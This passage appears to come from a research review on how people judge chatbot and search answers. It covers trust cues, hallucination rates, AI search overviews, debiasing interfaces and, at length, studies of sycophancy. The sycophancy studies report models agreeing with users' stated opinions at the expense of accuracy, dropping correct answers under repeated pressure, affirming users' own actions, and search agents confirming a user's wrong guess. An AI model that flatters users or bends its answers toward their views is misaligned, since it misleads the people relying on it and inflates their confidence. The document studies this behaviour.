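The last two rows are harder to explain. After the search, everyone read two new articles, one from each side, and the chatbot users showed a stronger preference than the search users for the one they agreed with. Sharma and colleagues call this opinion polarization, which seems too strong a term when people's stated opinions had barely changed. They tested six hypotheses, and only the result for agreement would have remained significant if they had corrected for that number. That result is large enough to be worth repeating with a current model.

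### What makes an answer look reliable

If readers can't check an answer, they have to judge it by how it looks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested two features, the answer's length and how confident it sounds. Their 301 participants saw questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

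The researchers first measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The score was how often a person trusted a randomly chosen right answer more than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence, meaning the probability that a model calculated for its own answer, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. This confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that did not reach the reader.

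In a second set of experiments, the researchers changed the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least. They also trusted longer explanations more. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. The extra text didn't help people spot errors. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest ones, a difference consistent with chance.

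Length and confidence can be sensible cues for judging an answer outside the laboratory. Someone who can explain an answer at length usually knows more than someone who can't, and people who say "I'm sure" risk embarrassment if they are wrong. But the experimenters asked the models for each length and level of confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so readers couldn't use either cue to judge accuracy. Language models can justify a wrong answer at length as easily as a right one, so length is a much weaker sign of accuracy in their answers than in a human expert's.

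People also trusted the models too much overall on the multiple-choice questions, although the choice of questions probably contributed to this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of them right. Participants used to better chatbot answers would naturally have expected more. As in Si's experiment, people gained nothing by overruling the model. They chose a different answer 18% of the time and were right in 33% of those cases, while the model was right in 39%.

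The direct evidence on whether citations raise trust is mixed, even though readers can check them and so might consider them a better guide than length. In Sharma's experiment, references made no difference to how one-sided people's queries were, and the two chatbots had similar results on the other measures. In Si's experiment, the group given both passages and explanations saw citations in the text but still accepted more than half of the wrong explanations.

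A citation doesn't make an answer correct, either. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes Halluhard, a test by Swiss and German researchers that checks whether a cited source exists and whether it supports what the model wrote. On research questions, giving Claude Opus 4.5 web search reduced the rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7%. Unsupported content fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%. A reader who only checks that the link leads to a real paper would miss most of the remaining errors. The questions were hard, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

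### AI summaries above search results

Many people now see AI answers at the top of search pages without asking for them. Bink's experiment tested what happens when such a summary is wrong by showing participants either links alone or links under an AI overview. Of the people who saw only links, 66% answered the medical question correctly, compared with 43% of those who saw a wrong overview above the links. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers (5.3 out of 7), so the people misled by the overview had little idea that they were wrong.

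The overview also reduced clicking. Of the people who saw only links, 85% opened at least one result, compared with 64% of those who also saw the overview. Across all three groups, including one with a coaching chatbot, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't. Judging by the number of clickers in each group, the different interfaces explain only about 4 percentage points of that gap. The rest could be because reading a page helps, or because careful people both click more and answer better.

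People can use links without clicking on them. One participant said they could tell without opening the websites that most seemed to say the treatment helped. But the summaries under the links weren't neutral. About 40% gave only a "yes" and 19% only a "no". When people first clicked on a result whose summary clearly took one side, that side was "yes" 97% of the time.

This may explain why the wrong overview didn't mislead everyone. Melatonin does help with jet lag, so the wrong overview's answer on that topic was "no". But 89% of the 85 people with the melatonin question got it right, so the overview misled at most nine of them. On the other two topics, antioxidants for female infertility and traction for back pain, the right answer was "no" and the wrong overview's answer was "yes". Only 42% and 33% of people got those right. The overview was probably most persuasive when it agreed with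 what people expected or with the links below it. This is an inference from the totals, because Bink and colleagues didn't report the overview's effect for each topic separately.

The experiment had no group that saw a correct overview. It shows how much a wrong summary can mislead people, but not whether summaries make people more or less accurate on average, which depends on how often the summaries are wrong. It also can't be used to estimate how often Google's real summaries are wrong, because the researchers made the overview wrong on purpose.

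### How often current models guess

A model does less damage by admitting that it doesn't know than by giving a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models admit this. The firm argued that ordinary tests encourage guessing because they give a point for a right answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one. Under that scoring, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains by guessing. If a wrong answer is penalized by a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, so the model does better by declining to answer. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to its difficult questions.

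The firm calls its main measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

The second number includes questions that the model declined or answered only in part. A rate of 59% therefore means that when the model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong.

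That was the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model with more factual knowledge isn't necessarily more likely to decline questions it can't answer. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest score for factual knowledge, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

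bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report from April, gives GPT-5.5, an older model, a score of 57% correct and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of 100 questions, it would answer 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly, so about 61% of its answers would be right (ignoring partial ones). A model with the same score and a hallucination rate of 4% would give fewer than two wrong answers, and 97% of its answers would be right. Readers should trust GPT-5.5's answers much less, even if both models' answers sound equally confident.

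These rates change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones, so the 59% in November does not show that OpenAI's models got worse. The rates are best for comparing models. They overstate how often someone will get a wrong answer to an everyday question, because the tested models answer from memory, without the web search that many chatbots use, and the questions are much harder than most of what people ask.

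### When a chatbot does better than a search

People can check claims faster with a chatbot. At the pace of Si's participants, someone reading explanations would judge about 44 claims correctly in an hour, compared with about 17 for someone reading passages. That makes chatbots a very good choice when mistakes matter little, as in a pub quiz or a casual argument.

Whether a chatbot also makes people more accurate depends on how often it is right, and on how well they would do without it. The results above allow a rough estimate of the accuracy at which a chatbot and a search come out even:

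break-even accuracy = loss when the AI is wrong ÷ (loss when it is wrong + gain when it is right)

In Si's experiment, a correct explanation raised accuracy by 8 points compared with the passages, and a wrong one lowered it by 19. Explanations would therefore help overall only if they were right more than about 70% of the time (19 divided by 27). ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, and its explanations did come out slightly ahead. In the car experiment, the AI tool raised accuracy by about 3 points when it was right and lowered it by 46 when it was wrong, so it would have to be right more than 94% of the time to help overall. The gain was small because the search engine already gave people the right answer more than nine times out of ten.

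The same reasoning suggests that chatbots could help most where search works badly. White and Horvitz's participants, for example, were no more accurate about medical treatments after searching than before. A model that reliably gave the Cochrane answer would make them much more accurate, even if they accepted it without question. The comparisons by Si and Spatharioti used models from 2023, which made far more mistakes than current ones, so the results probably understate how accurate people would be with a chatbot today.

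Better models also make it less worthwhile to check each answer. Reading the passages instead of the explanation took Si's participants an extra minute and a half per claim. If 22% of answers are wrong, someone who checks every one spends about seven minutes for each wrong answer they come across. If 2% are wrong, they spend 75 minutes. Most people would reasonably stop checking long before that if they were asking how many moons Neptune has, but it is worth spending 75 minutes to catch a wrong dose of a medicine.

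## What happens when the system leans towards the user's view?

The wrong answers in Si's, Spatharioti's and Bink's experiments were factual mistakes that did not depend on what the reader believed. But a chatbot's reply depends partly on what the user types, including any hints about their opinions, so its mistakes can lean towards the user's view.

### Three kinds of one-sided answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It is easy to confuse with two other problems.

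A model may simply follow the wording of a question. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) uses questions about MSG as an example. If a user asks "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful to humans in small doses?", a chatbot will probably list studies that found harm. If the user asks what evidence challenges that view, it will list studies that found no harm. Researchers call this change in the answer a framing effect. As with a narrow search query, the one-sided answer is a problem only if the user wanted an overall verdict.

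Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure MSG gives people migraines. Does it?" and the chatbot says they are right, although it answers "no" when the user gives no opinion. The question is the same both times, so the chatbot must have changed its answer because of the stated opinion, a behavior known as sycophancy.

A model may also handle evidence badly after a user suggests an answer. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked AI agents (models that can run searches and open documents) who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, an invented work. In one version, the user adds, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" An agent might search for Corvane's name, find a record that credits Corvane and confirm the guess without seeing the records that credit the correct author. Its reply would contain no flattery and would be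 based on a real document, so a reader could find the mistake only by checking the log of its searches.

### How far answers follow a stated opinion

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each stated an opinion, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified", and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half the prompts also told the model to focus on reasons either for or against the user's view. The other half just asked either whether the opinion was true or whether its opposite was. The researchers also swapped each opinion for its opposite and "believe" for "think". Six models answered every prompt ten times.

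Because every opinion appeared alongside its opposite, a model that ignored the user would agree half the time.

| Model | Followed an instruction to support or challenge | Agreed with an opinion that was only stated | Disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
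| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% | 48.3% |

Instructions changed the answers a great deal, but opinions changed them very little. Only GPT-5 Nano and Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model, agreed with stated opinions significantly more than half the time. The test probably missed a similar lean in Gemini, because it counted answers that took no side as failures to agree. Of the Gemini answers that did take a side, 54% took the user's. But the test also treated ten answers to the same prompt as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

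Adas and colleagues call the effect of instructions manipulation. That seems too harsh for matters of opinion, since a user who asks for the case against their own view should get it. The final "yes" or "no" also changed on matters of fact, which is more worrying. On whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, answers followed the instruction 75% of the time. Some models gave justifications based on curved surfaces, where the rule fails. Setting the models to reason for longer made no real difference.

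A model can also pick up the user's opinions from earlier conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o, a 2024 model) typical Republican or Democratic views through its memory or custom instructions, then asked about other subjects in new chats. The "Republican" accounts got more answers that mentioned the economy, and the "Democratic" ones got more that mentioned democracy. The study compared answers to only eight questions, so it shows that such a lean can occur but not how common it is.

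Arguing with a model has a larger effect than mentioning an opinion once. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly press GPT-5.4-mini to accept a wrong or alternative answer. With no special instructions, the model's accuracy under this pressure was 59.6%. Telling it to put accuracy first and change its answer only for new evidence or a valid reason raised accuracy to 81.9%, while telling it to agree with the user lowered accuracy to 8.7%.

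Some headline figures for sycophancy are misleading because changing an answer after a challenge is sometimes correct. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a test of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, that found sycophancy in 58% of interactions. That figure includes cases where the user was right and the model corrected itself. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases.

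### When an agent searches with a hypothesis in mind

Xiao and Yu built small artificial worlds to find out where a search goes wrong. Each of the 200 worlds in this experiment was a collection of very short documents about invented people and works. Three documents supported the right answer to a question, three supported a wrong one, and the rest were unrelated. The correct side could be identified because its documents were first-hand records from the time, while the wrong side's were written later. Since everything was fictional, a model could not answer from memory.

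The agents could search or open a document up to eight times in total. The researchers ran each world with no suggestion from the user and again with the user suggesting the wrong answer, then compared the results. They left out one of the ten models, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

Three of the remaining nine (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) lost no detectable accuracy. The table shows results for the other six, with every column except the last in percentage points. "Contrary evidence" means a document that supports the right answer.

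| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in finding contrary evidence | Drop in opening it | Gave the wrong answer after opening it, without and with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19%, 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1%, 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2%, 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23%, 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1%, 25% |
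| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5%, 18% |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. The search tool matched keywords, so it returned documents about the wrong person, much as a narrow query does for a human searcher. Qwen3-Next usually found contrary evidence but often did not open it. The last three models opened it nearly as often as before but still gave the wrong answer more often, so they seem to have weighed it badly.

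Paying some attention to the user's guess is reasonable, because people who suggest an answer are often right. When the researchers suggested the correct answer instead, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points. An agent with three documents on each side might also use the guess to break the tie if it missed the difference in their quality. Its mistake would then be failing to recognize that first-hand records deserve more weight.

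For this reason, Xiao and Yu say that their results could reflect confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy. They also had agents form their own hypotheses before searching. These hypotheses had smaller and less consistent effects, but they differed from the user's suggestions in content and were not always wrong, so the comparison can't show whether it matters who proposed the idea. The study also can't separate a preference for confirming evidence from a habit of copying names into the search box. The GPT-5.6 models might have done better with a search engine that matched meaning instead of keywords.

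Agents were also sensitive to the order of results. In a separate set of worlds, Xiao and Yu put a document supporting the wrong answer either above or below one supporting the right answer. Putting the misleading document on top made nine of the ten models give the wrong answer more often, by between 7.6 and 66 points. Missing responses made the tenth, Fable 5, hard to judge. When the researchers supplied all the evidence in full, so that the models didn't have to search, order had a detectable effect on only one model.

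### Telling an agent to look at the other side

Xiao and Yu then tested two extra instructions on six models, again suggesting the wrong answer. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table shows the change, in percentage points, compared with no extra instruction.

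| Model | Search for contrary evidence: change in opening it | Change in accuracy | Open a source for each candidate: change in opening contrary evidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
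| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

Asking for contrary evidence restored almost all of Sol's lost accuracy. The other instruction helped it less, perhaps because an agent that has seen only one candidate has nothing else to open. GLM-5 gained more accuracy than it had lost from the suggestion, but opened hardly any more contrary evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened more contrary evidence but became less accurate.

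Xiao and Yu treat matching each remedy to the stage at which a model fails as a hypothesis for larger studies, because their tests were exploratory and used selected models. Documents that an agent didn't open may also have influenced it, because the search results showed their titles and first few words.

### How agreement makes a careful person overconfident

A reader can apply Bayes's rule correctly and still go wrong by misjudging where the evidence came from. Suppose 100 people are each 60% sure of their answers to different questions, and 60 of them are right. Each asks a chatbot three times, and it agrees with them every time. They treat each reply as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, so their odds rise from 3:2 to 81:2, and all 100 end up about 98% sure.

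Suppose 100 people are each 60% confident in their answer to a question, and 60 of them are right. Each then asks a chatbot that agrees with whatever answer the user gives. Because the chatbot is as likely to agree with a wrong answer as with a right one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and their confidence should stay at 60%. If its agreement makes them nearly certain instead, 40 of them are now nearly certain of a wrong answer.

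Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a more general version of this. They model a user who follows Bayes's rule, tells a chatbot a hypothesis and receives examples. If the chatbot is neutral and draws the examples from the world, the user gradually approaches the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws them from what the user's hypothesis predicts. A user who takes these for a fair sample grows steadily more confident in the hypothesis, but belief in the truth does not increase on average across many such users. This happens even if the user has no desire to be proved right.

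A system can lean towards the user's view even when every example it gives is true, which makes the problem hard to notice. Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a version of Wason's number game in which the rule was "all three numbers must be even". The participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot built on GPT-5.1 then showed them more triples that all fitted the real rule.

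| Triples the chatbot showed | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Triples that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Triples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever the model chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A model given no instructions about which triples to choose had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Flattery was not necessary for this effect. In a fifth group, where the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about the triples, 11.8% found the rule. Random triples worked best, presumably because they gave a fair picture of what the rule allowed. More people dropped out of that group before giving a final confidence rating (16%, against 2% of those who saw confirming triples), so its exact figures are less reliable. The game also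 favours the theory, because people tend to make narrow guesses in it that confirming examples can't expose.

In longer conversations, the user's idea may also become bolder. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a perfectly Bayesian user offers a hunch, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also validates.

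### Do agreeable chatbots make people more extreme?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants had short conversations with chatbots about political issues such as gun control and abortion. The researchers told some chatbots to validate the person's views and others to question them. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs instead.

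According to Iyer, the agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group, and the disagreeing one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The agreeable chatbot also raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. These changes are small, although they followed a single brief chat. GPT-4o with no special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

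Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, reports that the third experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to separate the effects of facts and validation. Some chatbots gave facts, while others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for the changes in how extreme and certain participants' views were, while validation made the chats more enjoyable. Removing the validation but leaving the facts one-sided would therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without reducing its influence much.

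The effects look larger when people ask about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those given a non-sycophantic one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, so here too the user may have been missing one side of the evidence.

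Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 people. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 2025 version also used Reddit disputes in which the community had blamed the poster, and the models affirmed the poster in 51% of them. The human rate was zero only because the researchers had selected disputes with that verdict.

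Comparing an agreeable chatbot with a critical one can't show which of them changed people's minds. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) therefore uses a neutral chatbot as the comparison. An experiment needs a group that gets no AI advice to find out whether people would be better off without it.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants to each make ten decisions from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI model or decided alone. The ordinary model was clearly sycophantic and gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer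 together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposite.

This makes sense if people already know the arguments for their own side. The model gave about three opposing arguments for every five supporting ones, and the opposing ones were more likely to be new. Accuracy also rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, so some of the extra confidence people reported was probably deserved. A model told to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but didn't push them further apart than having no chat.

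These findings are consistent with Batista and Griffiths's if the harm depends on how much opposing evidence users see. The default chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's study apparently supplied very little, while Conlon and Schwardmann's supplied a fair amount. An everyday exchange with a chatbot could resemble either case.

### Which chatbot do people prefer?

People generally prefer chatbots that agree with them to ones that challenge them. Rathje's participants preferred agreeable chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw disagreeing ones as highly biased. Cheng's participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

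Users don't seem to want ever more agreement, though. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with versions of GPT-5.4-mini and found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary version and two more sycophantic ones. The version told to put accuracy first scored lower for respect and satisfaction, even though it was also told to be respectful.

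In that study, the chatbot version had no significant effect on how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed modest effects on opinion. Some loss of confidence may have been healthy, but users would rate the model lower for it, and developers who train models on such ratings risk making them more sycophantic.

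## Which changes to search results reduce the biases?

In experiments by Leung and Urminsky, people found broader search results just as useful as the ones they had asked for, whereas Naveed and Fain's participants rated a chatbot lower for putting accuracy ahead of agreement. Debiasing is any change to a person's task, training or interface meant to reduce a bias. To debias search, researchers have tried supplying different pages, displaying the same pages differently and getting searchers to think differently about them.

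### Supplying broader results

Broader results are meant to offset the effect of narrow queries. If a search engine adds pages about caffeine's risks when someone searches for its benefits, that person sees both sides. Leung and Urminsky tested this with a search engine they built, and didn't tell participants that it might ignore or widen their queries.

In the first test, 333 people typed a query about caffeine and health and were shown Google's top ten results for that query, for the benefits of caffeine, for its risks, or for both benefits and risks. People shown the benefits ended with the most favourable beliefs, and people shown both sides were in the middle. The least favourable beliefs came from people shown the risks and from people shown results for their own query. Most people write neutral queries about caffeine, so prior beliefs probably don't explain the result for the last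 group. The researchers also found that the most common caffeine queries on Google bring up results that lean negative. Broadening the results may therefore have corrected a negative lean in the available pages more than a bias in the searchers.

Three more tests compared a narrower version with a broader one. Higher numbers mean more positive beliefs about caffeine or about how thinking abilities change with age.

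| Test | Narrower version | Broader version | Average belief, narrower and broader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on age and thinking, 770 people | Results for the person's own query | A mix of positive and negative results | 3.28, 3.88 |
| Search on caffeine, 193 people | Results for the person's own query | Those results alternating with results on risks and benefits | 4.22, 4.72 |
| ChatGPT on age and thinking, 793 people | The "most relevant and accurate" answer | A balanced answer with pros and cons | 3.40, 3.98 |

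The reported t values imply effects of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Ratings of usefulness and relevance did not differ significantly in any of the tests. The chatbot test was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so users can't have rated the broader answers much lower.

These experiments measured people's beliefs about age and thinking without setting a correct answer, so a shift of 0.6 points could have moved people towards the truth or away from it. The researchers also compared group averages after the search, which can't show whether people with strong opinions changed their minds more than others. In their earlier caffeine study, making everyone use the same balanced query reduced the weight of prior beliefs by only about a seventh.

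A balanced list can make people less accurate. Students in Pogacar's study were right 65% of the time when most results were correct and 23% of the time when most were wrong. Suppose a balanced list would give 44%, halfway between the two. If 70 out of 100 people write queries that bring up mostly correct pages and 30 get mostly wrong ones, about 52 will answer correctly, compared with 44 if the engine gives everyone a balanced list. On these assumptions, balancing the results improves accuracy only when more than half of searchers would otherwise get mostly wrong pages.

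Balanced search results seem to do harm when the topic is vaccination. *Manipulating Google's Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing*, by Ludolph and colleagues (2016), describes an earlier experiment that varied the share of anti-vaccination sites in Google's results. People knew more about vaccination and viewed it more favourably when the results contained no such sites. Leung and Urminsky accept that broadening results can expose some users to misinformation while diluting it for others. They also see little use for broader results in simple lookups, since someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours doesn't need to know its height.

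A search engine could let users choose when to broaden a search instead of broadening every one. Of 101 people Leung and Urminsky surveyed, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button. But expressing interest in a survey takes little effort, and people may not use optional help when they are busy searching. Ludolph and colleagues describe a health-search experiment that compared the two approaches. Suggesting additional information did not significantly reduce people's tendency to look only for confirming cases. Automatically including opposite results did reduce it. For example, someone who entered "hypertension" also got results about low blood pressure.

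### Tools for keeping and sorting pages

Lau and Coiera (2009), in *Can Cognitive Biases during Consumer Health Information Searches Be Reduced*, tested two altered interfaces on their 227 students. Lau (2006), in *The impact of cognitive biases on information searching and decision making*, calls the one against order effects a "keep document" tool and the one against anchoring a "for/against document" tool. Someone who can go back to the pages they kept has less reason to rely on the one they remember best, and having to sort pages into for and against may make it harder to overlook those that contradict their view.

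The order of pages significantly affected answers on the ordinary interface (P = 0.026) but not with the first tool (P = 0.34). This is weak evidence that the tool reduced the bias, because the difference between the two results could be due to chance even though only one is significant. The original order effect was also doubtful, so there may have been little bias to remove. Accuracy did not improve significantly with the tool (P = 0.23).

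With the second tool, first answers still strongly predicted final ones (P < 0.001), and Lau concluded that anchoring persisted. But we would expect such a link even among people who weighed evidence perfectly by Bayes's rule. A better test is whether more of the people who started out wrong ended up right. Lau reports a 10.3% increase, which could be chance (P = 0.10). The second tool may therefore have been more useful than the first, even though it apparently failed to reduce anchoring.

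### An information box about vaccination

Ludolph and colleagues tried putting reliable information beside the results. About 280 people, divided into six groups, searched a version of Google that returned equal numbers of sites for and against vaccination, in random order. Some groups also saw a box with either a fairly clear definition of vaccination from the World Health Organization or a more technical one from Wikipedia. Three groups got a warning that they would encounter false or misleading information on the topic.

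People who saw the clearer definition knew more about vaccination afterwards, were less afraid of side effects and judged the quality of information more critically than those who saw the technical one. This comparison can't show whether the clearer definition helped or the technical one did harm. Even the clearer version was hard to read. On a standard readability scale, where higher scores mean easier text, it scored 23.7, a level that suits university graduates. The technical version scored −12.1.

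The warning seemed to help people who had the clear definition and hinder everyone else, although this pattern was not statistically significant. The pattern is plausible, because a warning that doesn't identify the false claims gives readers a reason to doubt the accurate pages too, unless they have something to check them against. The experiment tested knowledge and attitudes rather than how people weighed the pages, so the box could have taught them something without making them less biased.

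### Making some topics more prominent

Schweiger and colleagues used a subtler signal, the size of the words. Participants looked for information to help a fictional friend with depression, using a tag cloud, a set of clickable topics in which popular topics appear in larger type. Five tags named kinds of psychotherapy, five named drug treatments and four were neutral. The researchers told participants that experts had supplied the tags and used the larger ones most. Depending on the group, the psychotherapy tags were larger, the drug tags were larger, or all were the same size. The tags led to the same blog posts in every group.

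Overall, people read 7.0 posts about psychotherapy and 4.2 about drugs. When the drug tags were larger, people showed no significant preference in what they read, and afterwards rated the two treatments as about equally effective, which matches the evidence. Reading two expert posts in favour of drugs beforehand had a weaker effect. It led people to open somewhat more posts about drugs (d = 0.30), but did not change which tags they chose or significantly change their ratings.

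Schweiger and colleagues say that the tag cloud eliminated the bias. It seems to have done so by influencing people away from psychotherapy about as strongly as their beliefs inclined them towards it. Large psychotherapy tags made the original preference stronger. The tag sizes were also invented, and a cloud that exaggerated expert support for a useless treatment would presumably have been just as persuasive.

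Neither method changed the treatment people recommended to the friend, which was usually psychotherapy. This wasn't necessarily an error, because it is reasonable to choose between equally effective treatments on other grounds. Some participants mentioned side effects or a fear of addiction, although the posts they had read covered only effectiveness.

### Labelling and hiding results

A more direct way to counter selective exposure is to discourage people from opening pages that agree with them. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024), in *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, recruited people with firm opinions on milk, homework, vegetarianism or school uniforms. Each person saw twelve results, six on each side of the debate.

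Some participants saw a warning about confirmation bias, with advice to pick something else, on four of the results that supported their views. The page also hid these results until the person clicked a button to say they understood the risk. Other participants saw the same warnings on four results chosen at random, to test what happens when a system labels the wrong pages. A second experiment added groups who saw the warnings with nothing hidden.

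| What people saw | Clicks on agreeing results, first experiment (282 people) | Second experiment (307 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 58% | 53% |
| Warnings on agreeing results, nothing hidden | not tested | 41% |
| Warnings on agreeing results, which were hidden | 34% | 34% |
| Warnings on random results, which were hidden | 55% | 56% |

Hiding results that agreed with the reader clearly reduced clicks on them, but it arguably went too far. Half the results agreed with the reader, so an even-handed person would give those results about 50% of their clicks. People shown ordinary results gave them three to eight percentage points more than that, and people whose agreeing results were hidden gave them 16 points less.

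Warnings alone had a smaller effect, a 12-point drop from the ordinary page. This drop is about 2.4 standard errors, which is suggestive but would not meet the strict threshold Rieger and colleagues set because they were testing ten hypotheses.

In the second experiment, 56% of those who could reveal a hidden result never did so (65% when the warnings were random and 48% when they were on agreeing results). Labelled results made up a third of the list but got 12% of clicks when hidden, compared with 24% when visible. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people because it makes them skip results whether or not the warning is deserved, while a visible label leaves the choice to them. This is plausible, but the evidence that random labels did less harm when nothing was hidden also missed their significance threshold (P = 0.02).

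None of the displays detectably affected how much people's attitudes changed. The main analysis excluded participants who clicked on nothing, but they moved away from their original opinion about as much as those who opened pages. They may have learned enough from the list of results itself. Changing which results people click on may therefore have little effect on their conclusions.

Cau and Tintarev tested a more neutral label, which gave each page's position as "against", "neutral" or "supporting". They measured the variety of viewpoints in people's clicks with an index that is zero when every click goes to the same viewpoint. The index averaged 0.43 with labels and 0.32 without, but the difference missed their significance threshold (P = 0.026, against a required 0.006). It became significant only after they excluded the 49 people who had clicked on nothing, which is risky because the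 labels may have influenced who clicked. Clicks became more varied partly because people opened more pages that agreed with them and fewer neutral ones, so labels can help readers find their own side as well as the other.

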